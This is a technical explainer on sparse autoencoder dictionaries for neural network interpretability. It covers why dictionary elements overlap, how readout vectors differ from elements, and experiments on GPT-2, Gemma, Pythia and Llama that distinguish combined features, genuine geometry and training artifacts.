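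The features missing from a dictionary can also affect its elements. Dorrell's analysis implies that if a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" element must include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

### Opposite elements for one variable

The training objective can also produce pairs of latents with opposite directions (a cosine of −1). Some dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 contain such pairs, made up of latents that are active on 10–50% of tokens. Sun and others found that these pairs disappear if activations can be negative, so they come from the requirement that activations be non-negative.

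If a single quantity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, one latent with an offset of 0 has an average activation of 0.5. With an offset of 0.5 and two latents, one for values above the offset and one for values below, the average total activation is 0.25, so the penalty is halved. Dorrell proves that two opposite directions are always enough for a single quantity. When the penalty is small, one direction is enough if the quantity is at its minimum on more than half the data.

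An opposite pair of frequently active latents may therefore represent one variable in the network rather than two features that interfere with each other.

### Very wide dictionaries

As with the latent for red squares, a new element pointing straight at a data point can replace two latents and lower the total activation. With enough latents, feature splitting therefore keeps improving the dictionary until it has one element for each *ray*, a half-line from the decoder offset through one or more data points. Data points very close to the offset activate no latent.

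When the penalty is small, the best offset is the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm.

Most data do not fall on so few rays. Suppose two perpendicular features are both absent from most inputs, and their strengths vary independently on the rest. The best offset is then zero, and the remaining data points lie at every angle between the two directions. A wide enough dictionary would have elements at all those angles, with cosines between neighbours close to 1, even though the network has only two features. The angles between the elements would then depend on how the data points are spread out.

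Actual dictionaries are not close to this limit, since they have far fewer latents than data points. But training may approach it for some features sooner than for others. The model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* splits the loss into one term per feature, weighted by how often the feature occurs. Training can therefore give many latents to a common feature that varies in several dimensions while rarer features still have none.

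### The test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an existing dictionary of 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On 65,024 tokens of web text like that used in training, about 3,700 latents were active more than 0.5% of the time. None of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Including rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, again with no violations.

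Dorrell then applied the same dictionary to other layers. The table also gives the share of variance the dictionary did not explain at each layer.

| Layer | Unexplained variance | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (used in training) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

At layer 8, violating pairs appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. In one case, a latent that responds to foreign words in English text was active so widely on French text that a latent for words such as "as" and "like" was never active without it. On English web text, such grammatical latents are active almost only when the foreign-word latent is off.

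Dorrell also tested sets of up to 100 latents, concentrating on the 25 latents whose pairs came closest to failing. No set failed on web text, French or German, but a few failed on code.

These results fit the prediction that training removes strict hierarchies among latents, but the test is easy to pass. A latent active on 1% of tokens has an average activation of about a hundredth of its typical active value. If it reaches a fiftieth of that typical value on just one token where the other latent is off, the test permits every angle. A specific latent that fires alongside a general one 99.9% of the time could therefore pass. Only three pairs failed at layer 10, even though the dictionary there reconstructed the activity worse than a constant guess would.

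Dorrell acknowledges that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, that it applies to idealised dictionary learning rather than to a particular encoder, and that the tests covered only pairs and selected sets. A dictionary that passes these tests may still be far from optimal. For most pairs of rare latents, the result also cannot explain why their cosine is 0.6 rather than 0. The cause could be the network's geometry, an earlier stage of absorption, or incomplete training.

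### Training on the network's output

The standard objective rewards accurate reconstruction of a layer's activity whether or not the network uses that activity. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compares this objective, called *local* training, with two others on GPT-2 small. *End-to-end* training puts the reconstruction back into the model and penalises changes in its predictions. The third objective also penalises changes in later layers' activity.

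The table compares three dictionaries for layer 6 that reduced the accuracy of the model's predictions by similar amounts. The last column gives the average cosine between each element and its nearest neighbour, relative to the value under local training.

| Training | Latents active per token | Latents ever active | Nearest-neighbour cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69 | 26,000 | baseline |
| End-to-end | 28 | 22,000 | 0.166 lower |
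| End-to-end with later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.04 lower |

The language model is the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the training. Braun and colleagues suggest that local training splits features more finely than the network's predictions require.

The end-to-end dictionary shouldn't be treated as the network's true geometry, though, because its reconstructions led to quite different activity in later layers. The model may therefore have reached similar predictions through different computations. Two end-to-end dictionaries with different random starting weights also had quite different elements. The third method largely avoided both problems, but it reduced the average cosine by only 0.04. On this evidence, most of the overlap in the local dictionary does not come from leaving the model's output out of the training objective. Some of it could still come from the sparsity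 penalty, which all three methods share.

The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the training objective, because the three dictionaries differ in sparsity. Braun and colleagues found that the number of latents in use did not explain the difference in overlap, but they suggest that sparsity or output accuracy might affect it.

### Encoders and the shapes they can separate

Dorrell's analysis leaves out the encoder, which restricts the inputs that a latent can respond to. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that common encoders work best for different arrangements of concepts:

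- With a ReLU, or a version with learned thresholds, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others.
- An encoder that keeps the k largest activations can separate concepts by their angle, but it uses the same number of latents for simple concepts as for complex ones.
- Their own design, SpaDE, activates latents according to the distance between the input and a set of learned points. It assumes that concepts are separate in distance.

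In one test, the data formed clusters in a plane, and no straight line could separate one of the inner clusters from the rest. The best ReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on the inner one. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. An encoder with a fixed number of active latents explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when that number exceeded the cluster's dimension.

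These tests measured activations rather than the angles between dictionary elements, but activations can affect those angles. If an encoder cannot isolate a cluster, the latent for that cluster will also respond to neighbouring clusters. Because the latent's element depends on the average of the inputs that activate it, it may resemble the elements for those neighbours. This overlap would come from the shape of the encoder's boundaries. Hindupur and colleagues considered only mutually exclusive concepts and do not claim that SpaDE is best in general.

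The meaning of a cosine can also depend on the encoder. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes dictionaries whose elements are directions from those whose elements are points. SpaDE's elements are points. Its activations add up to 1, so apart from the offset, each reconstruction is a weighted average of the elements. Distances are more informative than cosines for a dictionary of points, because cosines depend on the choice of origin. For example, the points (10, 0) and (10, 1) have a cosine of 0.995, but they lie in opposite directions from their midpoint.

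### Different seeds, different elements

If the network alone determined the dictionary, training two dictionaries on the same data would give the same elements. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine between its encoder directions and the cosine between its decoder directions were both at least 0.7.

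Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for the small language model Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any other. The shared fraction was smaller for wider dictionaries and larger after longer training. It was also larger with the standard penalty on the sum of activations than with a fixed limit on the number of active latents.

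Dictionaries that reconstruct activity about equally well can still have few latents in common. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one design for Gemma 2 2B, the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activity nearly as well as the full one, but only 2% of its latents met the same strict criterion for a match, compared with 29% for the dictionary trained on 50 million tokens.

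Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree if training approaches the best solution and there is only one best solution, ignoring the order of the latents. If the dictionaries disagree, there may be several equally good ones, training may have failed to find the best one, or training may need more data.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence that several dictionaries can describe the same structure. They trained 96 dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each element reappeared, again requiring a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of elements reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The unstable elements contributed little to reconstruction. They differed individually between runs, but together they occupied similar subspaces with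 relatively few effective dimensions.

An experiment with known features reproduced this pattern. Of 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 lay in a shared plane. Training recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while elements in the plane had about a 25% chance of reappearing. Uncorrelated activations similarly left directions free to rotate without changing the covariance. In such cases, the plane comes from the data, but the angles between elements within it depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

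The type of dictionary also affects stability. The table compares three designs with about 60 active latents per token.

| Design | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of activations | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Learned thresholds | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Fixed number of active latents | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Stable elements depend on what the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable elements fell sharply. But a stable element can still be about 45 degrees from its counterpart, because the cutoff for a match is a cosine of 0.7. Two elements can therefore both reappear while the angle between them changes considerably.

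All runs of a given design also share a training objective. If that objective favours a latent for red squares or a gap in the latent for "dog", every seed may produce the same distortion. The most stable design in the table uses the penalty that Dorrell analysed, so its stability does not rule out absorption as the source of an overlap.

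## How to read and edit a dictionary with overlapping elements

A dictionary element describes what a latent adds to the reconstruction. When elements overlap, measuring how active a latent is requires a vector different from its dictionary element, and adding one element can disturb other features. Both problems arise regardless of what caused the overlap.

### Why an element is a poor detector

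Take the elements d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a data point x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. The obvious way to measure z₁ is to project x onto d₁, but this gives

d₁ · x = z₁ + 0.6z₂

As in the matching pursuit example, the first latent can therefore appear active when only the second is, even after a ReLU.

The vectors w₁ = (1, −0.75) and w₂ = (0, 1.25) recover both activations exactly:

w₁ · x = z₁ + (0.6 − 0.75 · 0.8)z₂ = z₁

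w₂ · x = 0 · z₁ + (1.25 · 0.8)z₂ = z₂

Each of these *readout vectors* is perpendicular to the other latent's element and has an inner product of 1 with its own. For any linearly independent elements, the readout vectors are the rows of

W = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ

because WD is then the identity matrix. Both vectors here have length 1.25, which is why overlap makes the estimates more sensitive to noise.

No matrix W can achieve this for a dictionary with more latents than dimensions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) therefore applies the formula only to the latents active on a given input, so the right readout vector for a latent depends on which other latents are active. Suppose the dictionary also contains d₃ = (0, 1). If latents 1 and 2 are active, the readout vector for latent 1 is (1, −0.75). If latents 1 and 3 are active, it is (1, 0), and using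 (1, −0.75) would give z₁ − 0.75z₃ instead of z₁.

A sparse autoencoder has only one encoder vector per latent, so that vector has to be a compromise. A learned offset can cancel the average leakage from other latents, but not its variation from input to input.

### Why encoder and decoder directions differ

In the example with two elements, the cosine between w₁ and d₁ is 1/1.25 = 0.8. In general, if two elements have cosine c, the cosine between each element and its exact readout vector is √(1 − c²), which is 0.995 for c = 0.1 and 0.44 for c = 0.9. A latent with a close neighbour should therefore have an encoder vector that points well away from its element.

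O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of this in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries on language model embeddings of scientific abstracts, where each embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. In a dictionary of 9,216 latents for computer science, the average cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.57. This cosine tended to be lower for latents whose elements were more similar to another element.

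The correlation was slight, so close neighbours are probably only part of the explanation. A single neighbour would need a cosine of 0.82 to lower the encoder-decoder cosine to 0.57. Many smaller overlaps could have the same effect, and so could background variation in the data that the encoder has to filter out.

Even when dictionary elements overlap, the best linear readout of a feature can point along the feature's own direction. For three directions 120 degrees apart and uncorrelated features of equal variance, a formula given by Shi and colleagues implies that the best linear readout of each feature is its own direction multiplied by 2/3. The other two directions lie symmetrically on either side, so tilting the readout away from one would bring it closer to the other.

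Costa and Tolooshams tested how the encoder affects overlap between dictionary elements, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents for the language model Pythia 160M. In one design, each latent used the same unit vector as encoder and decoder, with no offset. Pairs of latents that were often or strongly active together mostly had cosines near zero. With separate encoder vectors, such pairs tended to have positive cosines, but the inner product between one latent's encoder vector and the other's dictionary element stayed near zero. The separate encoder seems to have let elements overlap without causing many false readings.

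The language model was the same in both cases, so the autoencoder's design must have caused the difference in overlap. The experiment doesn't show which design better matches the model's own features, since sharing vectors could also force elements apart when the true directions overlap.

### The side effects of an edit

Raising a latent's activation by 1 before decoding adds its dictionary element to the reconstruction. Adding d₁ to x leaves the exact readout of z₂ unchanged, because w₂ · d₁ = 0, but raises the projection onto d₂ by 0.6. The side effect therefore depends on how later layers read the features. If they use projections, adding w₁ instead of d₁ avoids it.

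| Vector added to x | Change in the exact readouts of z₁ and z₂ | Change in the projections onto d₁ and d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ = (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.6 |
| w₁ = (1, −0.75) | 1.56 and −0.94 | 1 and 0 |

Miller and colleagues assumed projections when they proved their bound on side effects. The dictionary alone is not enough to tell which column applies, because that also depends on the weights of later layers.

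O'Neill and colleagues ran into this problem when they edited embeddings to steer a search engine. When they re-encoded a strongly edited embedding, related latents often activated too. They therefore searched for activations whose reconstruction would produce the intended values on re-encoding. This reduced the error when they switched on an inactive latent, but not when they switched off an active one. The method also evaluates edits by the output of the autoencoder's encoder, and a network's later layers may respond to the features differently.

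An element whose direction could be used to edit a feature may fail to detect that feature at all. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained dictionaries on a toy network with 22 well-represented features and matched each feature to the element with the largest absolute cosine. In a poorly trained dictionary, 17 of the 22 features had a match of at least 0.90 whose latent never fired when the feature was present. In a well-trained dictionary, this was true of 2 features.

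Some of these failures involved features stored in opposite directions. One element can match both features if the sign is ignored, but its latent fires for only one of them. Bal could still steer the network towards the other feature by reversing the element's sign. Switching the latent off had no effect on that feature, because the latent was never on when the feature was present.

### Cosines depend on the coordinates

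As in the earlier whitening example, a change of coordinates can make d₁ and d₂ perpendicular. Let M be the matrix with rows w₁ and w₂, and suppose the next layer multiplies x by a weight matrix V. We can replace x with Mx and V with VM⁻¹, which leaves the result unchanged:

(VM⁻¹)(Mx) = Vx

The data point becomes Mx = (z₁, z₂). Its activations are the same as before, but the elements are now (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. A different M could make the cosine 0.99.

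Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested such changes on two small image classifiers. Their predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between the internal representations of different images changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other. In both, an image kept about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. Cain compared images, but the same algebra applies to feature directions.

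This freedom is more limited in a language model, and Cain did not test one. Many language models rescale their activity to a standard length before each layer, and only rotations and reflections preserve the length of every vector. Applying a ReLU to each neuron separately also ties the computation to particular axes. Changing the coordinates can also change squared distances, which the reconstruction loss measures, so a sparse autoencoder trained on Mx may not learn the transformed versions of the elements it would have learned from x.

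Some researchers choose an inner product based on the data instead of the ordinary one. Whitening the data, for example, amounts to using

dᵢᵀΣ⁻¹dⱼ

where Σ is the original covariance. In the example with two independent sources, Σ⁻¹d₁ = w₁ and Σ⁻¹d₂ = w₂, so this is the same calculation as applying the exact readouts.

But whitening does not show whether a dictionary has found the true directions. Every square dictionary with Σ = DDᵀ also satisfies DᵀΣ⁻¹D = I, even if a rotation has mixed the features. Perpendicular elements after whitening confirm only that the activations are uncorrelated.

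Two proposals for language models use related inner products. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses one based on the covariance of the vectors with which the model scores possible next words. This inner product is meant to make concepts perpendicular if they can vary separately, because correlations in the data can distort ordinary angles. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines its inner product by requiring all dictionary elements to be perpendicular, so their perpendicularity cannot count as a finding. An overcomplete dictionary can meet this requirement only approximately, whatever the inner product.

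### Orthogonality between encoder and decoder vectors

The inner product between a readout vector and an element does not depend on the coordinates. If a change of coordinates M turns the element d into Md, it turns the readout vector w into (M⁻¹)ᵀw, and the two changes cancel. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses this fact to compare language models whose internal coordinates differ.

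It is also a reason to penalise overlap between one latent's encoder vector and another's element, rather than between two elements. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, use the penalty

‖WD − diag(WD)‖_F / (m² − m)

where W is the encoder matrix and diag(WD) keeps only the diagonal of WD. For d₁ and d₂ with their exact readouts, this penalty is zero even though the elements have a cosine of 0.6. A penalty on the cosine would push the elements apart.

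If the penalty were zero, re-encoding a reconstruction would not let one latent's activity affect another's. But the penalty cannot reach zero for an overcomplete dictionary if every encoder vector has an inner product of 1 with its own element. WD then has m ones on its diagonal and a rank of at most n, so the root-mean-square inner product between one latent's encoder vector and another's element cannot fall below the Welch bound. The penalty can therefore remove a leakage of 0.6 but not this small background.

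Muchane and colleagues hoped the penalty would discourage redundant latents and make the rest easier to combine, but they had no good way to measure whether it did. The clearest benefit was that fewer latents remained permanently inactive. They don't consider the penalty essential to their design.

### Comparing the cosine with chance and removing the mean

Suppose an ordinary dictionary has two elements with a cosine of 0.6. There are three readings of this overlap:

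- **Combination:** the network represents combinations of features, and the latents stand for them.
- **Geometry:** each latent follows one feature, and the network stores the two features along overlapping directions.
- **Fault:** training the dictionary produced an overlap that the network's features don't have.

A latent for red squares fits the combination reading only if the network itself represents red squares as something more than "red" plus "square", and is a fault otherwise.

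The easiest test is to compare the cosine with the cosines between an equal number of random directions, ideally drawn with the same covariance as the data. If the cosine is within the range for random directions, none of the three readings is needed. A higher cosine makes crowding an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out any of the readings. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* made this kind of comparison for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Cosines between nearest neighbours were substantially higher than for random directions, though few were extremely high. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97.

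Retraining with a different number of active latents can show whether the overlap depends on that setting. In the toy models in *Sparse but Wrong*, the average absolute cosine between dictionary elements was smallest at the correct number, because latents mixed features when the number was too high as well as when it was too low. If the overlap stays the same, it may still be an artifact of training, because all the dictionaries were trained with the same objective, which may favour overlap.

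To test for a component that all inputs share, one can subtract the data's mean before training or remove the mean's direction from the trained elements. In the earlier example of two inputs with a shared part s, removing s lowers the cosine from 0.8 to 0.

If the overlap disappears in this way, that counts against the geometry reading, because a component that never changes carries no information about either feature. The overlap also stops being evidence for combinations. The main risk is that the test also removes part of a real feature if that feature lies along the average direction. If the overlap remains, all three readings are still possible.

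*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) shows why common components matter. It found that the angles between the internal representations of 128 Wikidata entities were systematically shifted from 90 degrees, across several language models and layers. An inner product based on the inverse of the average of xxᵀ over 100,000 representations brought the angles back to around 90 degrees. Because that average includes the mean, the correction shrinks the mean direction as well as any other direction in which the data are large. Subtracting the mean alone would show how much of the shift came from it. The result concerns representations of whole entities and does not show that the features within them are perpendicular.

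### Counting joint activations

Because elements interact only on inputs that use both, Costa and Tolooshams weight each cosine by joint activity to get the *effective interference*:

cosine × frequency of joint activation × average product of the activations when both are active

Suppose two latents have a cosine of 0.6 and are active together on 0.1% of inputs, and the product of their activations averages 4 on those inputs. Their effective interference is 0.0024. A pair with a cosine of 0.1 that is active together on 10% of inputs, with an average product of 1, has an effective interference of 0.01, about four times as much. In their experiments, the overall squared overlap between elements rose during training while the squared effective interference fell from an early peak, so an average cosine over the whole dictionary would not have shown the improvement.

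The frequency of joint activation can rule out particular versions of the three readings:

- If the latents are never active together, the overlap cannot come from constructive interference, though the features could still be neighbouring values of one quantity.
- If the latents are active together as often as chance predicts, they cannot be exclusive combinations such as "red square" and "red circle". One latent also cannot have fully absorbed the other's role, because the general latent would then be off whenever the specific one was on.

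Cosines are not a reliable substitute for these counts. Leask and colleagues compared latents from two dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 and found that, above a cosine of 0.5, similarity of directions closely tracked similarity of activations (R² = 0.87). That supports using cosines to match latents between dictionaries. But within one dictionary, there is pressure during training against redundant latents, so latents with similar elements may well be active at different times.

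O'Neill and colleagues found families of latents, each with a general parent and more specific children, by looking at which latents were active together. In an astronomy dictionary of 3,072 latents, parents were typically active with their children about 11 times as often as the children were with one another, so the children had not fully absorbed their parents. But because the method selects latents that are active together, it would miss a general latent that its children had completely absorbed.

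### Varying the features independently

A factorial experiment presents every combination of two features, such as red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. If one latent responds only to colour and the other only to shape, the combination reading fails for these two variables. If the interaction test used in neuroscience finds an interaction in a latent's response, that latent is not pure, which rules out the geometry reading in its simple form.

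Applying the same test to the network's activity x can separate combinations from faults. Suppose the network simply adds a colour direction and a shape direction, but the dictionary has one latent for each combination. The latent for red squares has an activation of 1.41 on red squares and 0 on the other three, so its interaction is 1.41. For the network's own activity, the interaction is

(red + square) − (red + circle) − (blue + square) + (blue + circle) = 0

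The interaction therefore comes from the dictionary and is absent from the network at this layer, which rules out the combination reading for colour and shape. A vector pointing along the latent's element would have supported that reading. A small non-zero result is less informative, because rescaling activity to a standard length also produces slight interactions.

The four averages can also be used to estimate the feature directions without a dictionary. The average change from blue to red is the colour direction, and the average change from circle to square is the shape direction. If these directions are nearly perpendicular but the dictionary elements that follow colour and shape have a cosine of 0.6, the geometry reading is wrong. If the directions also have a cosine of about 0.6, the overlap does not come from the dictionary, so the fault reading is wrong.

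The experiment can only test variables that the researcher has thought of, and descriptions of latents are an imperfect guide to which variables to test. O'Neill and colleagues found pairs of elements across their astronomy and computer science dictionaries with cosines above 0.95 but quite different descriptions. In one pair, the astronomy description was about substructure in dark matter and galaxies, and the computer science description was about subgraphs. Each description came from a single field, so each may omit some of what activates its latent.

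### Decomposing the element and intervening

Decomposing an element tests whether a few others add up to it. One way to do this is to train a second dictionary on the elements of the first. The number of elements must be small because a large overcomplete dictionary can build almost any direction from enough of them. For comparison, the best five of 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions would account for only about a tenth of another random direction's squared length.

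If the decomposition fails, the element is not a sum of those parts, so neither the network nor the training made it by combining them. If it succeeds, all three interpretations remain possible, because the network itself may build directions from shared parts, as with the map of cities.

An intervention shows whether the network uses a direction. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) selected latents whose elements, according to the model's weights, should promote a coherent group of words. They switched off 100 such latents per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each with another latent of similar strength active at the same position. The selected latent had the larger effect on its predicted word in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. These latents therefore affect the output, but that is compatible with all three readings.

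To test the combination reading, a researcher can change only the part of an element that remains after decomposition. For a "Starbucks" element, this would be the part specific to the company, without "star" and "coffee". If changing that part has no effect on the output, the network does not appear to use a separate representation of the combination, at least on the inputs tested.

A researcher can compare two edits to tell whether a side effect comes from the geometry of the dictionary or from a fault. For d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), one edit adds d₂ and the other adds (0, 1), which is perpendicular to d₁. The table shows how each edit changes the network's readout of the first feature.

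| Network | Side effect of adding (0.6, 0.8) | Side effect of adding (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping features, exact readouts | 0 | −0.75 |
| Overlapping features, projections | 0.6 | 0 |
| Perpendicular features | 0.6 | 0 |

If the overlapping element gives the cleaner edit, the features cannot be perpendicular, so the overlap is not a dictionary error for this pair. If the perpendicular direction gives the cleaner edit, the overlap may or may not be an error, because a network that stores features along overlapping directions and reads them by projection would respond the same way. So cleaner edits from a nearly orthogonal dictionary, such as the name swaps in Miller and colleagues' experiment, do not show that the original overlap was a mistake.
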